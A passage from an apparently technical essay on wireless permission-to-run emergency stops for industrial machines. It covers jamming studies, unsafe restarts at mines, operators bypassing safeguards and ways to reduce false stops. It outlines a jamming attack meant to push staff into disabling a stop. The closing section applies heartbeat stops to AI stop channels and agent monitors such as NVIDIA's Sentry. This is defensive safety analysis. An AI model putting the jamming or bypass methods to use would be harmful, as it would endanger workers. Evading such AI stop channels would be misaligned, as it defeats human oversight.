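| 2.51 µW | 45% | 0.53 s | 51% | 2.0 s |

In the last row, people walking raised the average loss by only about five percentage points but almost quadrupled the longest gap, to 59 messages. A gap that long would practically never happen if each message had an independent 51 per cent chance of being lost. A half-second timeout would have caused a false stop at 0.40 microwatts with people walking, but only at the strongest interference without them.

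The link was a copy that used a fixed frequency, so a frequency-hopping system might do better. Each test lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, and a full shift could produce longer gaps. Even so, a site test should take place while people and vehicles are moving, and should record the longest gap as well as the share of messages lost.

Jacksha and Coder (2026), in *Awareness, misconceptions and management of wireless coexistence in mining*, argue that proactive management can relieve most of a mine's worries about interference. That seems right for equipment the mine controls, but managing its own radios does not stop a jammer outside the site.

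### A simulated bottling plant under jamming

In *Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (2026), Lenz, Michaelides and colleagues simulated such a jammer at RWTH Aachen University. In their virtual bottling plant, ten devices communicate over 5G at 28 GHz inside a building 50 metres long. Two controllers run the conveyor and the filling valves. The plant has no wireless stop button, but its sensor readings work like heartbeats. If they stop arriving for a set time, the controllers close the valves and stop the belt.

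The simulated jammer transmitted from outside the building in bursts that covered about half the running time. The belt normally stands still about 55 per cent of the time while bottles fill. As the jamming power rose, more messages were lost, the shutdown triggered more often, and the belt's idle time reached 80 per cent. Its moving time had fallen from about 45 per cent to 20, so production probably fell by more than half.

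The 80 per cent probably reflects the timing of the bursts. If the belt ran normally between bursts and stood still throughout each one, it would be idle 77.5 per cent of the time, close to the simulated result. A jammer that transmitted continuously at the same power would probably have stopped the plant altogether.

Reaching 80 per cent took about 30 dBm (one watt) with a directional antenna array and about 55 dBm (roughly 300 watts) without one. Decibels are logarithmic, so the 25 dB gap means the array needed about 1/300 of the power, not about half as Lenz and colleagues state. This makes the directional attack look much more practical, because a one-watt transmitter can be small and run on batteries.

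In the simulation, the number of repeated transmissions rose as the jamming grew stronger, then fell because almost nothing was getting through. Maintenance staff therefore can't tell from a low count of repeats alone whether the link is working well or has failed.

A gap in messages too short to trigger the shutdown can also do damage. In a separate attack, the researchers blocked one controller's outgoing messages for longer and longer periods. The plant spilled liquid twice because valve commands didn't arrive, and the final, longest block triggered the shutdown. A wired version of the plant also spilled twice, so the radio wasn't the cause.

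Lenz and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to real plants, though they expect jamming to affect other industrial wireless technologies more. That expectation is doubtful for the jamming power required, because walls block 28 GHz signals much more than 2.4 GHz signals, and the simulated plant's 5G link differs in many other ways from a frequency-hopping stop button. The simulation is better evidence of how lost messages reduce production than of how powerful a jammer needs to be.

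### The missing field test

No one seems to have published a trial of a real heartbeat stop in a working mine, farm or warehouse against a deliberate jammer that adapts to the link. The NIOSH and NIST team tested a real product, but the interference was ordinary Wi-Fi and the signals travelled over cables. In the Aachen team's test of deliberate jamming, the plant, radio link and jammer were all simulated.

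The closest thing to a field test took place at the Pennsylvania mine. Before building their copy of the link, Zhang and colleagues worked there with the machine manufacturer's representative and showed that a signal generator could disrupt the real remote control. The interference was deliberate, but the signal did not adapt to the link, and the aim was to explain a fault rather than measure a stop.

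Laboratory tests with real jammers also did not test the stop. In *CoFacS*, Lenz, Schachtschneider and colleagues (2025) jammed a real 5G link between parts of a simulated factory, which cut off all communication over it. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming via Spectral Perception*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) jammed a small wheeled robot from 2 to 4 metres away for five seconds at a time. They measured how far it strayed from a square path, not when it stopped. Their jammer stayed on one frequency, and they left jammers that follow the link to future work. Fabian and colleagues switched a real wireless stop thousands of times, but without a jammer.

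One likely reason for the gap is that many countries restrict or ban the use of jammers. The cabled set-up from the NIOSH and NIST study offers a way round this, because the signals stay inside the cables and shielded boxes. A tester could replace the access point with a programmable transmitter and try bursts slightly shorter than the timeout, noise that follows the link's frequency hops, and transmissions aimed only at messages sent after a button press. At each setting, the tester would press the button several hundred times at random moments and time how long the relay takes to open. If any delay exceeds the timeout plus the link's fixed delays, jamming can delay a real stop for too long as well as cause false ones, and the manufacturer has a safety fault to correct.

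## Restarting safely and preventing operators from bypassing the stop

A needless stop becomes dangerous when people walk up to the machine to restart it, or when they have restarted it so often that they disable the emergency stop.

### Two trucks that drove off

WorkSafe WA's Incident Report 286, dated 24 May 2021, describes a near miss that began with a false stop:

1. A communications trailer failed, which reduced the wireless coverage for a mine's driverless trucks.
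2. Two haul trucks stopped, and two operators went out to recover them by hand.
3. Staff believed that crewed and driverless vehicles had all lost communication and that no truck could resume by itself. Somebody therefore gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.
4. While the operators were moving to board, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost communication.
5. The trucks sounded two blasts of the horn, returned to their last command and drove forward.
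6. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved clear as the second truck drove past.

The two trucks had kept their own links but stopped because nearby vehicles had lost theirs. The control system projects a "safety bubble" around any vehicle that loses its link, and the trucks were waiting in a state called exception mode. When somebody deactivated the vehicles, their bubbles disappeared and the trucks could move again.

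A latched stop, which stays in force until a person resets it even if its cause has gone, would have kept the trucks from moving. They were stationary but not "halted" as ISO 17757 defines the term. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the operators did not check them. WorkSafe WA adds that earlier communication faults may have made the operators less alert to the danger.

Two years later, a similar restart ended in a collision. In August 2023, driverless equipment at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland lost communication, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, an article in Australia's Mining Monthly. An excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communication returned while the operator was on the way back, and a driverless truck already in position for loading reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt, but the operator couldn't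 move the boom in time to avoid damage. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects. If so, the truck probably restarted as designed, and the fault lay in the rules for restarting.

### Five rules for restarting

1. Latch every stop that a lost signal causes, including one caused by another vehicle's lost signal. Trucks also give way to ordinary traffic all day, and latching those stops would paralyse the mine, so the control system has to record why each truck stopped.
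2. Show the cause, both on the machine and in the control room. "Own link lost" and "waiting for another vehicle" call for different responses. Had the staff in Western Australia known that the two trucks were only waiting, they would have had reason to expect them to move.
3. Make "safe to approach" visible from a distance. One lamp that lights only when the machine cannot restart by itself is easier to read than a different light for each mode. An unlit lamp should mean "keep away", so that a blown bulb does no harm.
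4. Require a deliberate reset by someone who has checked that nobody is in danger. The reset should only permit a restart, and a separate command should start the machine. Nothing that people do to another vehicle may count as a reset.
5. Discard old commands. When the signal returns, the machine should wait for a new command that takes account of where people and vehicles are now.

Anyone who boards or reaches into the machine needs a way to keep others from resetting it, such as a key they take with them or a personal padlock on the isolator.

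The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 directive, covers part of the fourth rule. Supervisors may start a driverless mobile machine remotely only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or through devices such as cameras, and its protective devices are working. This requirement might not have prevented either incident, because the trucks apparently moved without a start command.

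Resetting the machine is more complicated when a stop button has lost its signal. Suppose five workers carry stop buttons for one conveyor and the battery in one unit dies. The belt stops, and the receiver should block a reset while that unit is silent. A colleague has to find the worker and check that they are clear of the belt before removing the unit from the group. A jammer silences all five units at once, and a supervisor who removed them one by one to restart the belt would have disabled the wireless stop.

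### Automatic resumption after brief dropouts

Latching the stop can turn a two-second dropout into a ten-minute interruption while somebody walks over, checks the machine and resets it. If the machine resumed by itself, the site would lose only a few seconds of work. Fewer people would also have to approach stopped machines, which is a safety benefit.

The main risk in restarting is that someone has reached the machine while it was stopped. A worker beside a conveyor may put a hand in within a second of the belt stopping, so the belt should never restart automatically. An automated guided vehicle that has lost only its link to the fleet controller can reasonably resume automatically, because its scanners still detect people. If the lost link carries the signal from a worker's stop button, the vehicle should stay stopped until someone resets it.

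For a haul truck in a closed zone, the designer can calculate a time limit for automatic restarts. Suppose the truck can begin a restart by itself only within 10 seconds of stopping, and then sounds its horn for 5 seconds before it moves. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 24 metres in those 15 seconds. The limit is therefore defensible only if nobody can be within 24 metres, plus a margin, of the truck when it stops. If someone might be closer, such as a surveyor at the roadside, the truck needs a latched stop.

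Automatic resumption also lets an attacker with a jammer choose when the machine restarts, because it moves again when the attacker switches the jammer off. If the stop latches, the attacker can halt the machine but can't restart it. Short bursts of jamming could make a truck brake and pull away repeatedly, wearing out its brakes and confusing everyone nearby. Capping automatic restarts, say at two in an hour before the next stop latches, would limit this and alert somebody to a failing radio.

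### What a false stop costs

An owner deciding how much to spend on a better link needs to know what the false stops cost. The annual cost of one kind of false stop is

*F* × (*HC* + *L* + *KB*)

where *F* is the number of stops a year, *H* the machine-hours lost in each, *C* the profit lost per machine-hour, *L* the labour for recovery, *K* the number of machines that brake and *B* the wear and damage to each. *C* should be lost profit, not lost revenue, and it is lower if the site can catch up later. *B* covers tyres, brakes, spilled loads and inspections after hard braking.

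The machine-hours grow quickly when a stop spreads. If one crew restarts the machines in turn, the first after *a* hours and the others at intervals of *b* hours, then

*H* = *Ka* + *bK*(*K* − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of machines, because each machine waits for those ahead of it in the queue.

This example uses invented figures for a mine with 20 driverless trucks. A truck earns $1,000 an hour, a two-person crew costs $200 an hour, and each sudden stop causes $150 of wear. The crew takes 30 minutes to restart the first truck and 6 minutes for each one after that. Single trucks lose their links 100 times a year, and once a month a network fault stops the whole fleet.

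| | One truck stops | The fleet stops |
|---|---|---|
| False stops a year | 100 | 12 |
| Trucks affected | 1 | 20 |
| Truck-hours lost per stop | 0.5 | 29 |
| Lost profit per stop | $500 | $29,000 |
| Recovery crew per stop | $100 | $480 |
| Wear per stop | $150 | $3,000 |
| Total per stop | $750 | $32,480 |
| Total a year | $75,000 | $389,760 |

Fleet stops make up about a tenth of the false stops but 84 per cent of the cost. A manager who tracked only the number of stops would probably spend money on the trucks' radios when the network needed it more. A second recovery crew would cut the loss from 29 truck-hours to 19 per fleet stop and save about $119,000 a year, provided both crews were available when the network failed.

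Crews in this mine also board a stopped truck 340 times a year, 240 of them after fleet stops. Each boarding risks a near miss like the one in Western Australia, so the owner should count boardings as well as financial costs.

The same figures make automatic resumption tempting. If half of the single-truck stops ended within seconds, it would save $600 on each of those short stops, or $30,000 a year, and avoid 50 boardings a year, though braking would still cause wear. It would save nearly $29,500 on each brief fleet stop, but 20 trucks would then start moving at once.

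### Why people bypass a stop

Each false stop delays the operator's work without preventing an injury. After enough of them, people come to assume that a stop means radio trouble, so disabling the emergency stop looks like a repair. If nothing bad happens in the following weeks, the decision seems to have been right, and they leave the bypass in place.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a checklist of 72 incentives to bypass a machine's protection. One is poor reliability, including false alarms, trips and restarts, but safety staff at four companies never recorded it when they applied the checklist to more than 40 combinations of task and safeguard. They rated one emergency-stop function, on a robot cell, as highly likely to be bypassed during programming, for reasons such as convenience and avoiding slower work. None of the safeguards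 was described as wireless, so poor reliability may be missing from the results only because wired equipment seldom trips falsely.

The best-known figures on how common bypassing is come from Germany. The HVBG, a federation of accident insurers that is now part of DGUV, studied bypassing from September 2003 to December 2005 and published its report in 2006. In 2004 its researchers collected 940 questionnaires, about 65 per cent of them from inspectors and safety professionals. They also recorded 202 actual cases of bypassing in metalworking companies.

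The federation's press statement, which DGUV still publishes, said that "at least 37%" of stationary industrial machines had protective devices bypassed, permanently or temporarily. The report's questionnaire asked about devices rather than machines, and respondents estimated that just under 37 per cent of devices were bypassed. If every machine had the same number of devices, the share of machines with at least one bypassed would be at least as large, so the press statement may be a fair inference. Both figures are expert estimates, not counts.

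In the recorded cases, bypassing a device took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of the cases needed no specially made or purchased tool. If each false stop lasts ten minutes, a 12-minute bypass saves time overall once it has prevented two stops. In 69 per cent of cases, people who had bypassed a device for a particular task left it bypassed when the machine returned to automatic operation. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors and safety staff rated the resulting danger at 4.2 on average, and the machines' operators rated it at 2.5. The researchers' explanation was that people who often work on a bypassed machine without injury come to regard it as safe.

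The successor survey ran from 2020 to 2022, and DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reported the results in February 2024. The 839 respondents estimated that 27.2 per cent of machines had bypassed safeguards, 17.2 per cent temporarily and 10 per cent permanently. Most respondents thought bypassing had declined over the previous decade. Comparing these results with the first study's 37 per cent can't establish a trend in either direction, because the two surveys asked different questions and recruited people differently. The first study also concentrated on metalworking, and the later survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 per cent.

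Neither survey measured wireless emergency stops. Most of the bypassed devices were guards and their switches, which interrupt work whenever someone sets up a machine or clears a fault, while a wireless stop interrupts work only when its link fails. Still, the surveys show how readily people disable protection that slows them down, and frequent false stops would give them a similar reason to bypass a permission-to-run link.

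Respondents to the later survey reported more bypassing where managers tolerated it at least sometimes. They estimated that 33 per cent of machines were affected there, against 22.9 per cent elsewhere, and 36.8 per cent reported an accident from bypassing, against 17.9 per cent. This correlation does not prove that tolerance causes accidents, but supervisors who praise fast restarts without asking how they were achieved are unlikely to discourage bypassing.

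Punishing operators doesn't remove their reason for bypassing the stop. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) traces most bypassing to protection that doesn't suit the way people use the machine. He considers a machine unsafe if it gives people a strong incentive to bypass its protection, and says companies must not operate it. On that view, a wireless link that loses its signal and stops a conveyor every hour is a safety defect, even if it responds to every press of the stop button.

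### Jamming a stop until somebody disables it

An attacker cannot keep a well-designed permission-to-run machine moving by jamming it. But they may be able to get the site's own staff to remove the protection:

1. The attacker jams the link for a second at a time, just long enough to exceed the timeout.
2. Staff find no fault, reset the machine and lose ten minutes.
3. The attacker repeats this until somebody fits a wire across the receiver's relay contacts or switches the wireless stop off.
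4. The attacker stops transmitting. The machine runs normally, and nobody's wireless button works.

If restarting takes ten minutes, six one-second jamming bursts an hour would keep the machine idle almost all the time. Bursts that short are hard to trace and look like an unreliable radio. If operators respond by bypassing the stop with a wire, an attack that only halted the machine becomes a safety hazard that lasts until somebody removes the wire.

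There seems to be no published case of anyone doing this to a machine's emergency stop. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a site that found the bypass wire would probably blame an impatient worker and never look for a jammer.

The closest parallel is in aviation. Airliners have a ground proximity warning system that alerts the crew when the aircraft is too close to terrain. The system relies partly on satellite navigation, so spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals, can give it a false position. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (2024) reported that spoofing affected about 900 flights a day in the second quarter of 2024, up from 200 in the first. False terrain warnings had become routine, sometimes occurring hours after the spoofing, and many crews were switching the warnings off. According to ABC 17 News, a commercial pilot described doing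 so in 2026 to silence the alarms.

Some of this is official procedure. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advised crews to inhibit the system's look-ahead function at cruise altitude, where their approved procedures allow it. This is sensible while the aircraft is above any terrain, but it becomes dangerous if the crew forget to switch the function back on before descending, just as the German machine operators often forgot or declined to restore their safeguards. In a paper on ICAO's website, the workgroup itself warned of an "increasing normalization of risk".

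These crews disabled a safety system because of a radio attack, and operators might do the same to a machine's emergency stop. There is no sign that the attackers wanted the crews to do this. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) names military forces as the main source of deliberate interference, and the false warnings appear to be a side effect. An aircraft keeps flying after a false terrain warning, but a conveyor earns nothing while it is stopped, so the pressure to disable its stop may be greater.

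As a defence, the aviation advice suggests deciding in advance how to work without the protection, and under what limits. For a conveyor whose wireless stop is jammed, a written fallback might allow the belt to run at a quarter of its speed with its wired buttons working and everyone outside the fence. A supervisor would unlock this mode with a key, and it would expire at the end of the shift. If the work can't be done from outside the fence, the belt stays off. Before approving the fallback, the supervisor should consider whether repeated signal losses could be deliberate, and have someone listen for a jammer.

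The receiver can also detect the most obvious bypass, wiring around the relays, by checking after every stop that the contactor feeding the motor has opened. A contactor that is still closed may instead have a welded contact, and in either case the machine needs a second way to cut the power. This check would miss a bypass that disconnects the receiver altogether, so someone should also press a wireless stop button at the start of each shift and confirm that the belt stops.

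## Reducing false stops without weakening the stop

People have less reason to bypass a wireless stop if it rarely halts the machine needlessly. A longer timeout reduces false stops, but the machine travels further after someone presses stop. It makes sense to try remedies that get more heartbeats through first, and to lengthen the stop delay only if false stops persist.

### Site planning and licensed spectrum

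The cheapest remedy is to find the interfering radios and move or retune them. According to *On the Suitability of Wi-Fi for Interconnecting Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments* (2025), disturbance in real plants often comes from other Wi-Fi devices. The site usually owns these, so it can move an access point, narrow its channel or switch it to another band.

The staff who run the Wi-Fi may not know that it disturbs other radios. *Cross-Technology Interference* (2025) describes an experiment in which low-power sensor radios shared a band with Wi-Fi. The sensor messages took up to 13 per cent longer to arrive near 802.11g equipment and up to 40 per cent longer near the older 802.11b, while the Wi-Fi lost only a modest share of its packets. Replacing old access points could therefore help a stop link even where nobody has complained about the Wi-Fi.

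Planning mainly takes staff time. The plan fails when the site changes, for example when a contractor brings in a hotspot, so somebody has to approve new radios and repeat the survey.

A licensed band keeps other lawful users off the frequency. German rules, for example, set aside 3.7 to 3.8 GHz for private 5G networks. *Accurate and Efficient Prediction of Wi-Fi Link Quality Based on Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Wi-Fi is noticeably cheaper to buy and maintain than private 5G, which is also likely to involve licence fees. A large plant may still save money with 5G, though a warehouse with one conveyor probably would not. Michaelides and colleagues report that Bosch saved more than €200,000 a year by replacing wired and Wi-Fi networks with 5G.

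A licence doesn't stop someone who is willing to break the law from jamming the signal. Michaelides and colleagues conclude that operators can't fully prevent jamming of industrial 5G and should concentrate on detecting it and limiting its effects.

### Frequency hopping and avoiding busy channels

IO-Link Wireless divides each 5-millisecond cycle into three parts and changes frequency between them. Each jump is large enough that a reflection cancelling the signal on one frequency is unlikely to cancel it on the next. An engineer can also block the link from using channels that the site's Wi-Fi occupies.

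Avoiding a busy channel can reduce false stops more than hopping does. The hopping link beside a 40 MHz Wi-Fi signal stopped the machine every 7 seconds. If it skipped the Wi-Fi channel and lost 1 per cent of heartbeats elsewhere, it would average 32 years between false stops, though bursts of lost heartbeats would make the real gain much smaller.

Many radios have these functions built in, so they add little cost. A buyer should still check for both, because the stop button in the NIOSH and NIST tests used only channel hopping. A fixed block list goes out of date when somebody moves an access point. An adaptive list can shrink until few channels remain, and if the button and receiver hold different lists, they lose contact and the machine stops.

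Hopping also makes jamming harder, because the jammer has to follow the hops or spread its power over the whole band. Michaelides and colleagues suggest spread-spectrum transmission as well, which spreads a signal over more bandwidth than its data needs. The wasted capacity hardly matters for a stop button, which sends very little data. A jammer with enough power across the band defeats both methods.

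### A second radio on another band

With two radios, the button sends every heartbeat twice and the receiver uses whichever copy arrives first. Cena, Chiavassa and Scanzio (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Parallel Wi-Fi Redundancy with Deferral Techniques*, recorded two Wi-Fi links side by side for more than 26 days. Out of 4.5 million pairs of packets, one link lost seven packets, the other lost one, and no pair lost both of its packets.

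The test conditions were favourable, since the computers were about three metres from their access points. Wi-Fi also resends a packet until it gets through, so problems on the link mostly cause delay. Delays in the test varied by a factor of more than 1,000, and a heartbeat that arrives after the timeout stops the machine just as a lost one does. The second link also helps with delay, because the machine stops only if both copies are late.

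Sending every message over two links doubles the airtime, which can cause interference. Cena and colleagues reduce the airtime by sending the second copy only if no acknowledgement of the first arrives within a set time. That wait adds to the stop delay when the first link fails, so a stop button should send its "pressed" message on both links at once.

The benefit of redundant links depends on their failing at different times. Both test channels were in the 2.4 GHz band, and Cena and colleagues recommend separate bands where possible. According to *Improving Effectiveness of Seamless Redundancy in Real Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (2022), software and physical effects on radios and antennas can reduce the benefit in practice. A flat battery shuts down both radios in the same unit, and a steel tank may block both bands.

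Extra radios also help during handovers. In *Zero Delay Roaming for Mobile Robots enabled by Wireless TSN Redundancy*, a warehouse robot used several Wi-Fi 6 radios to keep roaming and interference from interrupting its communication.

### The rule for combining two links

A receiver with two links can let the machine run on either heartbeat or require both.

| Situation | Either heartbeat suffices | Both heartbeats required |
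|---|---|---|
| Both links clear, button not pressed | Runs | Runs |
| One link jammed, button not pressed | Runs | Stops at the timeout |
| Both links jammed | Stops at the timeout | Stops at the timeout |
| Button pressed, both links clear | Stops, if a press overrides both heartbeats | Stops |
| Button pressed, one link jammed | Stops, if the clear link reports the press | Stops on the press or at the timeout |

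If each of two links were silent beyond its timeout for 0.1 per cent of a 2,000-hour working year, one link alone would keep the machine idle for two hours. Requiring a signal from both would raise that to about four hours, while accepting a signal from either would cut it to 7 seconds if the links failed independently. If just 5 per cent of each link's silence affected both, the machine would be idle for about 6 minutes, so removing shared causes would help more than improving either radio.

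Letting the machine run on either link's heartbeat is safe only if a press reported on one link overrides a "not pressed" heartbeat on the other. Each heartbeat should also carry the state of both contacts in the button. Otherwise, if the contact that feeds only the second radio sticks, an attacker who jams the first radio can keep the machine running after the button is pressed, because the second radio still sends "not pressed".

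A second link also makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for a heartbeat. The draft second edition of IEC 62745 requires the rate of undetected errors to stay below 1 per cent of the dangerous failure rate specified for the stop function. The error rate is calculated by multiplying the chance of an undetected error in one message by the number of messages an hour and the number of receivers listening, so doubling the messages doubles the rate.

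Installers can choose the wrong rule by accident. If they wire the second receiver's relays in series with the first, as they would an extra stop button, the machine needs both heartbeats and stops more often than before. If they wire the relays in parallel, a stop press that only one receiver picks up does not open the circuit. A single safety controller that reads both receivers can let a stop press on either one override the other's heartbeat. It should also raise an alarm when either link fails, because otherwise the machine will keep running on the remaining link and nobody will know the backup is gone.

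### A cable or optical link where the machine is fixed

A fixed conveyor may not need a wireless stop. A pull cord along the belt lets a worker stop the conveyor from any point, and a jammer can't affect the cord. If workers need portable buttons, a cable can replace any radio hop between a relay station and the machine. These wired options are worth considering before buying a second radio for a fixed machine.

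Cables also allow a shorter timeout. In July 2026 tests with safety checks, the longest delay Beuster and colleagues measured on wired Ethernet was just under 10 milliseconds, far shorter than the longest delays on private 5G or Wi-Fi.

The main drawbacks of a cable are that it has to be installed and can be damaged, though a cut stop cable at least halts the machine. Optical fibre is immune to radio interference. Radio jamming doesn't affect infrared sent through the air either, but dust or a person's body can block the beam. IEC counts infrared as "cableless" in the draft, so the machine must still stop when the beam fails.

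A cable doesn't protect messages from an attacker already inside the network. When Lenz and colleagues altered commands in transit in their simulated bottling plant, the wired version spilled liquid four times, as often as the version with a good 5G signal. A stop circuit therefore needs its own cable or a protocol that detects altered messages.

### Slowing down before stopping

A vehicle can slow down after a short silence and stop only after a longer one. Take the earlier vehicle, which moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 m/s² and could wait 450 milliseconds if it had to stop within 2 metres. If it slows to 0.5 metres per second after 250 milliseconds of silence, it can wait about 1.8 seconds before the full stop and still use only 2 metres:

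| Time since the press | Vehicle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 s | Continues at 2 m/s | 0.60 m |
| 0.30 to 1.05 s | Brakes to 0.5 m/s | 0.94 m |
| 1.05 to 1.85 s | Continues at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m |
| 1.85 to 2.10 s | Brakes to a standstill | 0.06 m |

The table covers the worst case, in which the link fails just as somebody presses the button. A "pressed" message that gets through at any point still triggers the full stop immediately. A forklift that blocks the signal for one second would now cause a slowdown instead of a false stop.

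The drawback is that the vehicle slows down more often. At ten heartbeats a second with 1 per cent independent loss, two misses in a row would slow it about every 17 minutes. The speed control also has to be as dependable as the stop, since a vehicle that failed to slow would travel well beyond 2 metres.

Two stops that cover the same distance can cause different amounts of harm. Slowing suits a vehicle approaching a person, but a conveyor roller that has caught someone's sleeve keeps pulling at the lower speed. The risk assessment also has to justify waiting 1.8 seconds. Designers also have to settle whether the vehicle may speed up again when the signal returns, because the IEC draft requires a deliberate action before hazardous operation resumes after a lost signal.

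### Continuing for a limited time under onboard sensors

The last resort is to let the machine keep running without a heartbeat while it uses its own sensors to detect people, as a driverless tractor might do when crossing an area without mobile coverage. This doesn't require a better radio, but the machine must detect people well enough to replace the protection the link provided.

The limit should apply to the total time without a signal. Suppose a tractor may run for 30 seconds without a heartbeat, and each heartbeat resets the allowance. A jammer that let one heartbeat through every 29 seconds could keep the tractor moving all day, and a stop button pressed just after a heartbeat would take almost 30 seconds to work. An allowance of 30 seconds in any ten minutes would stop the tractor soon after this jamming began. The tractor should also have a distance limit, and a lamp to show that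 its remote stop may not work.

Sensors can't detect every reason for pressing a stop button. A worker may see a colleague caught in the implement behind the tractor, out of view of the tractor's forward cameras. The link to a nearby worker's stop button therefore still needs its short timeout.

### Telling jamming from fading or a flat battery

A count of lost heartbeats can't show why the link failed. Xu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*, tested four kinds of jammer against small battery-powered radios. Even on a heavily congested channel, about 78 per cent of packets arrived, whereas a nearby jammer could cut delivery almost to zero. But delivery also falls to zero when a battery dies or the sender moves out of range.

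Comparing message losses with signal strength separates these cases. If the sender has stopped transmitting or moved away, the receiver measures little radio energy. If it measures a strong signal but can't decode messages, another transmitter is probably interfering.

| Messages | Signal strength | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None arrive | Low | Flat battery, broken unit or blocked signal | Find the worker, then check the unit |
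| Some arrive damaged | Low | Distance or fading | Check the radio path and the receiver's position |
| None arrive, or many arrive damaged | High | Jamming or strong interference | Send a technician with a spectrum analyser and alert security |

In a further test, every jammer Xu and colleagues tried fell clearly within the range they had marked as jammed. The method still can't distinguish an attacker from a faulty machine that radiates noise. *WiFi Pathologies Detection using LLMs* (2025) lists noise from other devices as one cause of lost packets, along with collisions between transmitters that can't detect each other.

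Other clues can help explain why the signal was lost. If each heartbeat includes the battery level, the last one received will show whether the battery was nearly flat. Fading often affects only one worker's button, while a jammer near the receiver blocks the signals from all of them. But an attacker who jams only one button can make the loss look like a local fault.

The response team should use the diagnosis to decide where to go and what to bring, but the diagnosis must not cancel the stop. Whatever the cause of the lost link, pressing the stop button can't reach the machine until the link is restored.

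A half-second timeout also leaves too little time for a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues measured delivery over 200 packets at 20 a second, which takes ten seconds. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) found that a longer observation window reduces false alarms but makes short bursts of jamming harder to detect. In its test, the chance of detection passed 50 per cent for both types of jamming with a window of 10,000 delivery reports.

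Detectors also make mistakes when radio conditions change. Lenz and colleagues ran 20 simulated network attacks to test a detector that looks for unusual message timing. It caught 19 on the wired plant with no false alarms, but over a poor 5G channel it caught 15 and raised 17 false alarms. When they trained it on a good channel and used it on a poor one, it raised alarms so constantly that nobody could have told an attack from normal operation. These attacks did not include jamming, but a detector that can't distinguish a weak signal from an attack should not decide whether a machine keeps moving.

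### Authentication under draft standard prEN 50742

Authentication protects a stop link against forged heartbeats, but it can slightly increase false stops. Authentication will soon become more common because the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, requires protection against "corruption". The European standards body CENELEC is writing prEN 50742 to show manufacturers how to comply. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a final draft was out for its last vote in October 2026.

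The December 2025 draft, *Safety of machinery - Protection against corruption*, defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data that could lead to a hazardous situation. A forged "not pressed" message fits that definition, but jamming fits it poorly because the receiver rejects the damaged messages and the machine stops.

The draft grades protection by safety-related security level, from 0, with no specific security measures, to 3, against sophisticated attackers. Beuster and colleagues tested what these levels cost on IO-Link Wireless with a 5-millisecond cycle:

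| Configuration | Added to each message, to/from the device | Devices per track |
|---|---|---|
| No safety checks or authentication | 1/2 bytes | 8 |
| Level 0: safety header and error check | 7/8 bytes | 4 |
| Levels 1 to 3: authentication added | 11/12 bytes | 2 |

The safety checks alone would halve the number of devices per track from eight to four, and authentication would halve it again to two. All devices on a track share 37 bytes for incoming messages, and four authenticated devices would need at least 44. Three would fit by that arithmetic, so something else in the schedule must limit the track to two. An IO-Link Wireless cell has at most 15 tracks, so its capacity would fall from 120 devices to 60 with the safety checks and to 30 with authentication as well.

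Levels 1 to 3 added the same number of bytes on this radio, so level 3 used no more capacity than level 1. A stop button that sends ten heartbeats a second also doesn't need a 5-millisecond cycle. A longer cycle might make room for more buttons, but Beuster and colleagues did not test one.

Authentication can't stop jamming because it only lets the receiver check who sent a message it has already decoded, and a jammer prevents the decoding. It also lengthens the message, which makes it slightly easier to destroy. If one bit in a thousand arrives wrong, an 8-byte message fails 6.2 per cent of the time and a 12-byte message 9.2 per cent. With ten heartbeats a second, a limit of three misses and no retransmission, a false stop would occur every 7.4 minutes with the shorter message and every 2.4 minutes with the longer one. The difference would be negligible on a good link, and it is no reason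 to leave out authentication.

### Checklist

These measures lower the false-stop rate by getting more heartbeats through in time:

- Survey the site's radios, and move or retune those that interfere.
- Use a licensed band if the site can justify the cost.
- Choose a link that both hops and avoids busy channels, and keep its block list current.
- Add a second radio on another band, let either heartbeat suffice, and make a press override both.
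- Replace fixed radio hops with cable or fibre.
- Report battery levels, and change batteries before they run out.

These measures leave the link as it was and only lengthen the stop delay:

- Lengthening the timeout or allowing more missed heartbeats.
- Accepting older heartbeats from queues or slow retransmissions.
- Waiting for a diagnosis before stopping, which no design should do.
- Slowing down first, which need not lengthen the stopping distance.
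- Continuing under onboard sensors, which needs a limit on total time and distance.

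## Building an AI stop channel on renewed permission

An AI stop channel is any technical way for an authorised party to halt an AI system or the chips it runs on. Like a wireless stop button, it can use a send-to-stop link or a permission-to-run link. With a permission-to-run link, an authority keeps renewing the system's permission to continue.

NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware design for monitoring AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), uses a stop command. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it monitors agents from a security domain separate from the host computer, and NVIDIA says that if an agent tries to leave its boundary, Sentry can quarantine it within milliseconds. This is much faster than waiting for a permission to expire, but it works only if the monitor detects the problem and can act on it. Renewed permission works even when nobody can reach the system,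 but it causes some false stops.

### Which way the heartbeat travels

An agent can send heartbeats without having a permission-to-run link. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for agents to report their state to a server. In the October 2026 draft, each agent declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. If nothing arrives for 2.5 intervals (25 seconds for a 10-second interval), the server marks the agent "unreachable" and notifies the dashboards and programs that follow that agent.

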